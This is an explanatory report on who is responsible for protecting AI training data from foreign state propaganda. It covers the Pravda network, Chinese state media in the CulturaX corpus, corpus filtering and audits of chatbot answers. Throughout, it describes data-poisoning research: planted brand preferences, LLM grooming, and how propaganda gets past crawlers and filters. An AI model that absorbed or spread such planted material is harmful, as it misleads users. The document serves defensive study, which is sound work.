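# Who is responsible for protecting AI training data from foreign state manipulation

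## How web text becomes training data, and what being responsible for it can mean

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting text and needs an enormous amount of it. Developers typically copy most of that text from the open web and call the collection a training corpus. Anyone can publish on the web, so a government that wants chatbots to repeat its version of a war or an election can try to get that version into the corpus. It can publish the same claims on thousands of pages, as the Pravda network of pro-Russian sites does. It can also run its own news outlets or censor pages that contradict it.

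Engineers call it data poisoning when someone deliberately places material in training data to change how a model behaves. Corpus integrity means that nobody has covertly shaped the corpus to steer a model. Nobody is clearly responsible for protecting that integrity currently, but quite a few organisations could do part of the work, because a page has to get past several of them before a model learns from it.

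### From web page to model

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in how a web page, such as a news article, becomes training data. The site owner decides who can put text on the page, the crawler's operator decides which pages to copy, and the model developer decides what to keep.

The site owner also has some say over copying. A web crawl is the automated copying of pages into an archive, and an owner can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a small text file on the site. Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that gives away a large archive of the web, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that two lines in that file are enough to keep its crawler out. The file works because crawler operators choose to obey it. It doesn't keep propaganda out of an archive, since propagandists who own sites want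 their pages copied.

Common Crawl then picks the addresses to visit. It doesn't copy the whole web, and usually takes only a random part of any one site. Even so, Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, all collected in two weeks, which is more than any staff could read. Much depends on this step because no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched, as Paris et al. (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. They name C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb and FineWeb among the corpora that developers have built from Common Crawl's archive, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) traces filtered text from that archive into the most widely used language models. The big AI companies also run their own crawlers, which outsiders know much less about.

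Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking them. It gave this explanation in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to an article in The Atlantic that accused it of misleading publishers. It leaves unwanted addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. But *Netherlands*, a short trade report by Piracy Monitor, says Common Crawl removed two million Dutch news articles on request, so either "cannot" is too strong or Common Crawl only hid the articles. In either case, it cannot remove text from copies that developers had already downloaded.

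The developer is responsible for filtering. Most companies keep their methods private, but the Allen Institute for AI published every step for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. They dropped spam and adult sites using a blocklist, a list of web addresses to exclude. They then applied simple rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, full of symbols or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates brought the total to 9.7 billion. A small program sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality, and the team drew more heavily on the higher tiers, repeating some of the best pages up to seven times. The final mix contained about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one for every eighty at the start.

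So a page in the archive may well never reach a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identified 36 pages in two Common Crawl archives that came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of machine-made text, and found only one of them in FineWeb. But the Olmo 3 filters measure things like length, repetition and style. None of the steps above tests whether a page is true or who paid for it, so a propaganda article in clean English has a fair chance of passing them all. Adding one line to the blocklist would exclude a known propaganda site, but someone has to identify the site first.

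The developer then runs pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the text in the corpus. Afterward, the developer tunes the model on much smaller sets of worked examples, sample conversations and graded answers. Because the developer chooses most of this material, tuning is a second chance to correct what the model learned from the web.

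It's hard to say how good that chance is. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that contained planted praise of one company over a rival. When the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, their largest model favoured the praised company 71.5 percent of the time, against 52.5 percent for a model trained without it. Tuning on ordinary chat and safety data then shrank the 19-point gap to less than three points. That's encouraging, but the test covered preferences between brands such as Citroen and Renault, in models far smaller than any commercial chatbot. A political story that thousands of pages repeat for years might be harder to remove.

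### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also use a page it wasn't trained on. In retrieval, it searches the live web while it answers; OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes this as a way to get current information and cite sources. Training and retrieval can use different crawlers, which can follow different rules. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI separates its search crawler from the collection of training data and no longer promises to follow robots.txt when a user's request makes ChatGPT fetch a page.

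The difference matters a lot once someone discovers a bad source. In retrieval, a business can block the source quickly without changing the model. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes a setting called "blocked_domains", where a business that builds on Claude can list sites to exclude from its search results. If the business blocks a site by mistake, it can delete the entry. The block only covers searches for which somebody has set it, and a propagandist can move to a new address.

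A trained model has no such switch, because it doesn't keep the article as a separate record that an engineer could find and delete. Each page shifts many parameters slightly, and other pages shift the same ones. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact removal as producing a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one trained by the same procedure on the same corpus without the removed text. Matching that model's answers on a list of test questions isn't enough.

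The sure way to achieve this is to retrain the model from the beginning. Ettinger and colleagues put the full training of the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, at about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, or $2.75 million at market rates. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls retraining prohibitively expensive for models of this size and above. A rich company could perhaps afford to do it once, but doing it again each time a researcher uncovers another network of fake news sites seems out of the question.

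Researchers are trying to develop a cheaper alternative called machine unlearning, which aims to weaken particular knowledge in a finished model. The method is not yet reliable. Xu and colleagues warn against confusing removal with suppression, where the model stops giving an answer but the text still influences it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews experiments in which supposedly forgotten information came back when the researchers rephrased a question or translated it into another language. Propaganda planted on the web poses a further problem because it enters models during pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared facts that two image-and-text models had learned in pretraining with facts that the researchers had added afterwards. Under unlearning, the added facts vanished almost at once, while those from pretraining faded much more slowly.

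All of this makes timing important. A warning about a hostile site is worth far more to a developer before pretraining than after it.

### The actors

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the Allen Institute control filtering, pretraining, tuning and much of retrieval. They can search their own corpora, but they usually don't know who is behind a given site.

Platforms and archives, such as Wikipedia, web hosting companies and Common Crawl, control what appears on the web and what crawlers collect from it. They can see accounts and edits, or patterns across millions of sites, but they don't build the models and may never learn which pages a developer used.

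Security and intelligence agencies track foreign influence operations as part of their work. An agency may have known for years that a foreign government runs a particular set of sites, but it does not build training corpora and often has reasons to keep what it knows secret.

Standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write the procedures that companies follow to show they have taken proper care. Their existing advice on data security fits this problem badly. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, finds that familiar measures like encryption and access controls deal with many risks to AI data but do not stop poisoned training data. These measures keep intruders away from stored files, but in this case the developer itself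 copied in the bad page. Sherman also recommends that companies "Know Your Supplier", much as banks run checks on their customers. That is sensible advice for someone who buys a dataset from a university, but it is much harder to follow when the suppliers are 33.1 million web domains.

### Four senses of responsibility

People often mean different things when they argue about who is responsible for a corpus. They may mean whoever caused the harm, whoever could have prevented it, whoever had a legal duty, or whoever has to answer for the failure afterwards, and these can be four different parties.

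Suppose a foreign ministry pays a marketing firm to publish 5,000 pages claiming that a neighbouring country's main reservoir is contaminated. The neighbour's intelligence service has had a list of the firm's sites for a year but has not shared it. A hosting company keeps the pages online, although sanctions law forbids it to do business with the firm. A developer trains a model on the pages, and the model generates advice not to drink the tap water. A parliamentary committee then summons the developer's chief executive to explain.

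The ministry caused the harm. The intelligence service could have prevented it by sending an email. The hosting company had the legal duty, although the lawmakers who wrote the sanctions weren't thinking about training data. And the developer has to answer in public for something that, in this story, no law required it to prevent. (One could fairly add that the developer helped to cause the harm as well, since it chose to train on the pages. Real cases are at least this messy.)

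In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty within governments, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed asking what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it, though ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who ought to have known. He didn't want to blame the most senior official by default, or to blame the organisation as a whole, since then no person has to answer for anything.

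*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning, where many teams build one system and it may be impossible to trace a failure to any of them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. Engineers seem to limit their own responsibility in a similar way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which they accepted responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. This position is easy to take with training data, and it is partly right, because Common Crawl only copies what other people publish and a developer can't read billions of pages.

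Law and economics offers a way to assign responsibility among the many parties involved without deciding who is to blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The loss should therefore fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider, because that party then has a reason to act.

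In the reservoir story, the least-cost avoider looks like the intelligence service. It could have sent an email, and the developer could have added a line to a blocklist, with almost no effort, whereas retraining the model afterwards could cost millions. But the email is useless if the developer ignores it, and the developer can't write the line without the email, so the least-cost way to avoid the harm requires both to act. Both steps also carry risks, since sharing the list might expose a secret source and a careless blocklist could exclude an honest newspaper. Calabresi's scheme also needs a court that can make the least-cost avoider pay, and it's hard to picture one ordering an intelligence service to pay for having kept quiet.

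Cost alone, then, doesn't determine who is responsible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to what each actor contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For training data, this means asking four questions about each actor.

What an organization can be responsible for depends on what it can see, what it can do and at which stage, what the law requires of it, and who can hold it to account if it fails. A developer has the text and an agency may have the names of the people behind it, but neither is much use without the other. Common Crawl can leave a site out of its next archive but can't withdraw the last one. A company may have strict duties about sanctions or copyright and none about propaganda. Customers can leave a developer and regulators may be able to fine it, while an intelligence service usually answers to ministers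 and to committees that meet in private. Common Crawl has accepted donations from AI companies, and it states that no donor controls what it collects or removes. That protects its independence, but it also means companies that rely on the archive can't use their money to get a hostile site removed.

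## The Pravda network and the evidence that it reaches AI models

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that copy pro-Russian news, machine-translate it and republish it in dozens of languages. Hardly anyone visits them, and many researchers suspect that the operators intend the content for AI models. Much of the argument about propaganda in training data has therefore been about this network. The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. Common Crawl has archived tens of thousands of the network's pages, and chatbots sometimes cite them after searching the web, but researchers have not yet shown that any model learned anything from them in training.

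### Who runs the network

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by the French government's service for detecting foreign interference online, describes 193 sites in three groups. The oldest group goes back to 2013 and mostly carries harmless local news for towns in Russia and Ukraine. The second appeared in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and addresses Russian speakers there. The third consists of five sites with "pravda" in their names, which opened in June 2023 for readers in France, Spain, Poland and the German- and English-speaking countries.

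Software copies all of these sites' articles from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. The five "pravda" sites published 152,464 articles this way in less than three months, apparently without anyone checking them. For example, one French article called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column".

In old copies of the sites, VIGINUM found the logo of TigerWeb, a web design company in Crimea, and an email address that belonged to its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) confirmed the link a year later in *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). It is less clear who pays TigerWeb. VIGINUM noticed technical similarities with Inforos, a group of sites that the US government attributes to Russian military intelligence, and suggested that TigerWeb might be a contractor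 for a client VIGINUM couldn't identify. The EU imposed sanctions on the company and on Shevchenko in 2025, but the sites are still publishing.

DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) counts more than 150 sites in the Pravda network, which publishes in over 80 languages. Its five biggest sources are TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, all Russian state-sponsored outlets. So the network mostly republishes Russian state media in more places and more languages, without a banned broadcaster's name at the top.

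DFRLab followed one story through the network. A Belgian radio station that normally covers entertainment reported in a short article that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had told the Belgian prime minister by phone that the situation at the front was "catastrophic" and that he was running out of soldiers. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and it probably never happened. On 3 February 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels repeated the story in a total of eleven languages.

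Anyone who searched for that call afterwards would have found many pages describing it and almost none denying it, because newspapers don't usually report that a phone call did not take place. Researchers call this a data void, a subject with so few reliable pages that a propaganda site may be the main source. The idea comes from work on search engines, but it applies just as well to chatbots that use them.

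Nobody has an exact figure for how much the network publishes. The most quoted estimate, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The project counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours and scaled the average up to all 97 sites it knew of. This method is rough because a few sites publish far more than the rest. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half the articles in the sample, and the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. The project therefore thinks its estimate is too low. Pulse-Z, a European news site, cites figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000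 a day in May 2025.

### Are machines the audience?

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it. The group's main argument is that the network makes little sense as a way to reach people. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting an average of 29 seconds. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, their pictures overlap, and sometimes the homepage doesn't scroll. RT's website works well, so Russian propagandists know how to build a site for human readers. The group also points to the timing, since the first of the "pravda" addresses dates from February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

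This inference is reasonable, but there are other explanations. TigerWeb's founder was building similar news sites in 2013, years before AI chatbots were widely used. His company also sells search engine optimisation, which means designing sites to rank higher in search results. VIGINUM found that the French Pravda site ranked poorly for broad searches such as "France Ukraine" but came top of Google for "leader palestine syndicate". A company that knows how to mass-produce pages for search engines might have kept doing so, especially if its client pays by the article and never checks the visitor numbers. The American Sunlight Project itself allows for two other motives. The network may want to saturate the web so that journalists and Wikipedia editors pick up its stories, or it may want people to see the same claim in several places, which tends to make it more believable.

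The closest thing to an admission came from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that in January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Russian officials had therefore heard the idea, but this doesn't establish that any of them had hired TigerWeb to carry it out.

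The motive may not matter much to a developer, because a copied RT article has the same effect on a training corpus whether TigerWeb intended it for a model, for Google or for nobody in particular. Motive matters more to a government that wants to punish someone, or to a standards body that has to define an attack.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, is the most direct attempt to find out whether the network's pages have got into training data. The researchers first looked for the pages in Common Crawl's archive, which held 37 from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

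Part of the reason is that the site makes copying easy. Its robots.txt file works with a sitemap, which lists the site's pages for crawlers. Ordinary sites publish sitemaps too, so this is weak evidence of intent. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software also began to rate the site as more valuable in late 2024, and so visited it more often.

Forty thousand pages is a large increase, but it is less than 0.002 percent of a single crawl. The text that Graf and colleagues planted to sway their small models made up a share of the corpus about fifty times as large. Common Crawl also seems to miss most of what the network produces. At the rate the American Sunlight Project measured, the site aimed at the United States could publish 40,000 articles in a little over three weeks.

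Pravda's share of the pages on a particular topic may be a better measure than its share of the whole archive. If the archive contained a hundred pages about a Ukrainian village and sixty came from Pravda, the network would supply most of what a model could learn about the village, however small its share of the archive's two billion pages. DFRLab counted only English text and expects the imbalance to be worse in languages with less text online. It also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, although that was a different kind of attack.

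Even so, DFRLab goes too far when it says that this concentration of propaganda will "almost certainly" skew future models. Filters such as Olmo 3's remove duplicates and favour quality, so they seem likely to catch a badly translated article that appears on dozens of sites.

VIGINUM published its first list of the network's sites in February 2024 and an updated one that December. Nearly all of the 40,000 pages entered the archive after the first list came out, so in this case the names were already public. Common Crawl copies the web and hasn't promised to leave out propaganda, so the list was useful only to developers who knew about it and chose to apply it.

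### What a model could recite

In the second half of the audit, DFRLab tested whether a model had learned propaganda from the web, using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model has been pretrained but hasn't had the later tuning that turns it into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked how the model continued it. If a model produces the rest almost word for word, it was very probably trained on that text, and usually more than once.

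This could not test Pravda itself. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and almost a year before Common Crawl began to archive the English site in earnest. DFRLab says so openly. The audit therefore contains no evidence, in either direction, about whether any model has learned from Pravda pages. (A newer base model of similar size would settle a good deal, but companies rarely release them.)

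So the researchers tested older propaganda. In January 2023 RT published an article promoting the false story that the United States ran sinister biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When given the article's first sentence, Llama reproduced the article almost word for word.

This is good evidence that text from Russian state media got through Meta's filters and stayed in the model. DFRLab attributes the result to the repeated archiving, which is plausible, though other websites may have reprinted the article and outsiders can't see what else Meta used. A model that can complete an RT story from its first line may still describe the story as false when a person asks about it. The base model has had none of the tuning that would affect how it answers that question.

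Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian campaign, was much less successful. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from its outlet Reliable Russian News during 2023, yet the researchers couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of them. DFRLab takes this as a sign that the pages never entered Meta's training data, but Llama may also have seen each page only once and memorised none of them. It could still have picked up a claim that thousands of the pages share, which the completion test would miss because it detects only memorised wording.

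In 2024, Google's threat analysts gave the name Glassbridge to a Chinese operation in which a group of public relations firms pass off Chinese state media as independent news. The operation failed to get its articles into Common Crawl because its sites show an article's text only after the browser runs JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. DFRLab checked several of the archived pages and found no article text in any of them.

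Some material on the Glassbridge sites did get through, because the firms also host paid press releases that don't depend on JavaScript. Llama reproduced nearly all of a release from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, advertising a documentary about the Iraq war. It also gave the correct phone number and web address for a company named in another release. The CGTN text also appeared on PR Newswire, an ordinary commercial service, so the model may well have learned it there instead.

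In both operations, luck and web design seem to have mattered as much as strategy. This isn't very reassuring, because any competent web developer could fix the Glassbridge pages, and nobody at Common Crawl or Meta had decided to keep them out. DFRLab advises searching the public archives for known propaganda before training begins. It worries most about small developers and those who release open models, since they rely more on public archives and may have less capacity to filter them.

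### The dispute over chatbot answers

Most of the public argument has been about chatbots rather than archives. It began in March 2025 with a report by Sadeghi and Blachez for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells the ratings. They reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 percent of the time. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the test used 15 false stories, and the chatbots debunked them in 48.2 percent of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 percent.

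Those chatbots are now long out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. But NewsGuard's account of it shaped the debate. It said that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated" in the output of Western AI systems. The American Sunlight Project had estimated that the network published about that many articles in a year, which is a different claim. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest. In its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection*, the company's chief operating officer describes how two sets of its own data removed the false claims from a model's answers.

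Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published the best-known reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known false claims that journalists had debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

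Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8 percent, and in just four of those did they use the site to back up the claim. All 34 citations followed either NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across every kind of question. Since the citations appeared only where reliable sources were scarce, they blame data voids. (NewsGuard could hardly object to the idea. Its own co-chief executive had made the same diagnosis in October 2024, as the title of Crovitz's *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* makes plain.)

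The low rates are useful, but the inference that data voids explain the results better than grooming does is shakier. A groomer would expect to succeed first on obscure subjects, because fewer other sources cover them. The paper acknowledges that a campaign could target such gaps, but replies that Pravda copies everything indiscriminately and so doesn't appear to be targeting anything. But a network that publishes on every subject will also fill the gaps, whether or not it aims for them. Grooming and data voids therefore aren't really rival explanations, since publishing in bulk is one way to exploit a void.

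Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, while Copilot gave almost all the answers that cited Pravda, so most of the false answers didn't link to Pravda. The models might have taken the false claims from other websites, learned them in training or made them up. Counting citations can't show which, and the authors acknowledge that they didn't test every alternative.

Eighteen months later, the Global Disinformation Index, a British nonprofit, reported much higher figures. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent, out of 128 answers each. The Index built its questions from known data voids.

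One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The Russian defence ministry had announced its capture, but according to the Index, Russia had not taken the village. Claude reported the ministry's announcement and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as fact.

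The 70 percent figure counts every answer that repeats the claim, including those that flag or contradict it. The more worrying answers present the claim as true. Claude did this in 28 percent of the answers that repeated the claim and Mistral in 48 percent, or about 20 percent of all Claude's answers and 34 percent of all Mistral's. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20 percent for Mistral.

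### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between 5 percent and 70 percent comes from different definitions. Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed a false claim, while the Index's headline figure includes answers that mention one. When only confirmations are counted, the Index's figure falls to 20 or 34 percent, compared with Alyukov and colleagues' 5 percent.

The choice of questions explains some of what is left. Every question behind the Index's figures came from a data void, and a person who asks a chatbot about the war in general would see far fewer false claims. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a similar effect in ISD's test of four chatbots. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributes to the Russian state, and biased questions produced more such citations than neutral ones. These percentages don't measure how often ordinary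 users encounter propaganda. AI companies would have to publish data on what people ask before anyone could estimate that.

Obscure questions can't be the whole explanation either. Ten of the 13 questions in the Harvard study were narrow, and the chatbots cited Pravda only about 11 percent of the time on those. The Index covered a broader set of sources, including TASS, RT and Sputnik, and newer models that may search the web more readily. It also analyzed the text of the answers, because Claude sometimes searched without giving citations, and a study that counts only links would miss those cases.

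This evidence mainly concerns retrieval. Claude's source for the Volnoye story was a Russian report from 19 July 2026, which was almost certainly too recent to be in its training data. The Index's results therefore show what happens when a chatbot searches a web full of Russian claims, but provide almost no evidence about what models learn from their training data.

One test does isolate the trained model. The Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models in English, Estonian and Russian. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) explains that the models had to answer without web search. Anthropic's Claude models did best, while The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Mistral's came in the bottom third. A version of Claude graded the answers, which might have favoured Claude models,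 although Estonian disinformation experts had calibrated it. A low score also doesn't show that a model was trained on more propaganda, since it may have had the same training data as its rivals but less careful tuning.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), the largest study of retrieval, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election, on behalf of a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The assistants cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences in 34.6 percent of answers to questions in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1 percent of these hostile citations. Nearly all the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions, most often on subjects with plenty of other coverage.

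That is hard to reconcile with either side of the earlier dispute. If well-documented subjects produce the most state-media citations, then data voids are not the main cause, and if Pravda supplies 1 percent of them, neither is covert grooming. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame the way assistants choose sources in Russian. They found no increase before the vote, and the answers were generally factual, so citing TASS doesn't necessarily mean an answer is false. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* shows the same language gap on a smaller scale. Russian state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and for none of the 98 matching English ones.

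There may also be a commercial reason. Leading Western newspapers charge for access while state media are free, according to a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. FDD (2026) argues that chatbots favor pages users can open, so they often send people to the state outlets.

### Who should act, on each reading

If the danger lies in training, developers have to deal with it before pretraining because of the costs described earlier. They can start without secret intelligence, since VIGINUM and the American Sunlight Project have both published lists of Pravda domains. Anyone building a corpus can remove those domains in an afternoon. But a small developer may not have anyone whose job is to know that the lists exist and to keep up as the network moves to new addresses.

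Under the data-void explanation, many more organisations have a part to play. Alyukov and colleagues want search engines to put warnings on searches that return few reliable results, and to pass those warnings on to chatbots. They also want news organisations to cover neglected subjects, and AI companies to let researchers examine their systems. They say explicitly that none of this relieves AI developers of responsibility.

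These are sensible proposals, but reporters can only fill an information void about something real. A newspaper that can investigate a laboratory in Armenia still can't keep pace with a network that can invent thousands of events a day, each attached to a village or building that no reporter has had reason to write about. Lawfare gives the example of false stories that Zelenskyy had bought a hotel and casino in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht. Once enough fringe sites have linked his name to those properties, a search for them together finds little except the false stories.

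The Global Disinformation Index proposes that AI companies use a constantly updated exclusion list of sites that hostile states are known to run. It has long compiled lists like this for advertisers, so it has an interest in the idea. In its own trial, it gave Claude a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it.

The list blocked the sites almost perfectly, but it made no clear difference to what Claude said. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers under one condition and 13 under the other, and the Index accepts that the sample is too small to show a difference. The most likely reason is that the claims had already spread to sites that weren't on the list. A defence ministry's announcement can reach a chatbot through any newspaper that quotes it, and nobody would want to block all of those newspapers.

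An exclusion list also does little about the pattern in Latvia, where most of the hostile sources were openly Russian and no one needed to expose them. A developer could label TASS as state media without hiding it from users, who may have good reasons to want the Russian government's version. With Volnoye, too, Claude's better answer didn't depend on blocking anything or on a government warning. Claude said who had made the claim and that nobody else had confirmed it. Whether a chatbot does that consistently is up to the company that trains it.

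## Chinese state media in training data, and what counts as manipulation

Chinese state media produce far more text than the Pravda network, and the evidence that they influence AI models is stronger. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Nature published in May, found wording from Chinese state media in 3.1 million documents of a public training corpus. Commercial models could recite some of it. But most of those documents came from ordinary websites, so a blocklist would miss most of the material. The officials behind the original text were probably thinking of Chinese newspaper readers rather than AI, so it isn't obvious that this counts as manipulation.

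### State wording in a training corpus

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or curated, whether or not the outlet admits it. The first contains about 530,000 articles, published in commercial and party newspapers from 2012 to 2022, that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The second contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

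The researchers compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a corpus built from Common Crawl's archive. They scored the overlap in five-word sequences between each document and each article on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. A web page that copies an article can score low because it also contains menus, adverts and other stories. When two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, they saw signs of copying in 86 and 95 percent of them.

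The matches made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The ratio falls to 12 if Wikipedia's wording is counted on any site, which is a fairer comparison because other sites copy Wikipedia too. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the match rate was much higher, between 3.28 and 23.98 percent depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

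Blocking Chinese government domains and known Chinese news sites would miss most of this text. According to the supplement, only 12.2 percent of the matched documents came from a Chinese government domain or one of 3,383 known Chinese news sites. The ten domains with the most matches include Xinhua and the People's Daily, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The top domain, which belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, supplied just 4,059 documents, or about one in 760 of the matches.

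A blocklist of all those government and news domains would leave almost nine-tenths of the matched documents in the corpus. It would also delete roughly 38 documents for each match removed, because the same domains supply 7.64 percent of all the Chinese documents. The list of domains is probably incomplete, and some of the other 37 may reflect state influence that the matching didn't catch. Still, a longer list seems unlikely to solve the problem.

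The study shows that matching the text works better, but a developer would first need a collection of scripted articles to match against. Academics spent years building the one used in the study, which covers one country and stops in 2022. Most matches also involve only part of a page. A company's news page might contain two paragraphs of official phrasing about a party congress and ten about pumps, and a filter that deletes whole pages would remove all twelve.

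The supplement suggests that the wording gets into the corpus in two ways. Common Crawl copies newspapers that have to print the government's scripts. Probably more often, official phrases spread across the Chinese internet until people use them without being told to. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart calls this spread "recirculation" through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages.

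### From the corpus to the answers

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what they train on. To test whether their models had seen the same material, the researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The comparison was demanding because those common phrases include legal notices that thousands of websites repeat.

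Many of the state phrases are slogans, such as the full name of Xi Jinping's official doctrine, and a model could pick those up from almost any Chinese page about politics. The test shows that the wording was in the training data, but not where it came from. The researchers also got models to reproduce some three-sentence passages they had drawn at random from scripted articles, and exposure to slogans can't easily explain that.

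The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had learned very little Chinese. The researchers further pretrained copies of it, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. They then tuned every copy with the same English examples and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics.

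After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no change). The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, and so did the one trained on ordinary web pages, even after 64,000 documents. After the same number of documents, the one trained on scripted articles said that China is a democracy whose system "fully reflects people's democracy".

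The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers don't present it as a measurement of any commercial model. The scripted articles came last in pretraining, and models tend to retain recent material best. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be mixed with billions of other pages. But the slant survived the tuning that followed, unlike most of the brand preference planted in the experiment by Graf and colleagues.

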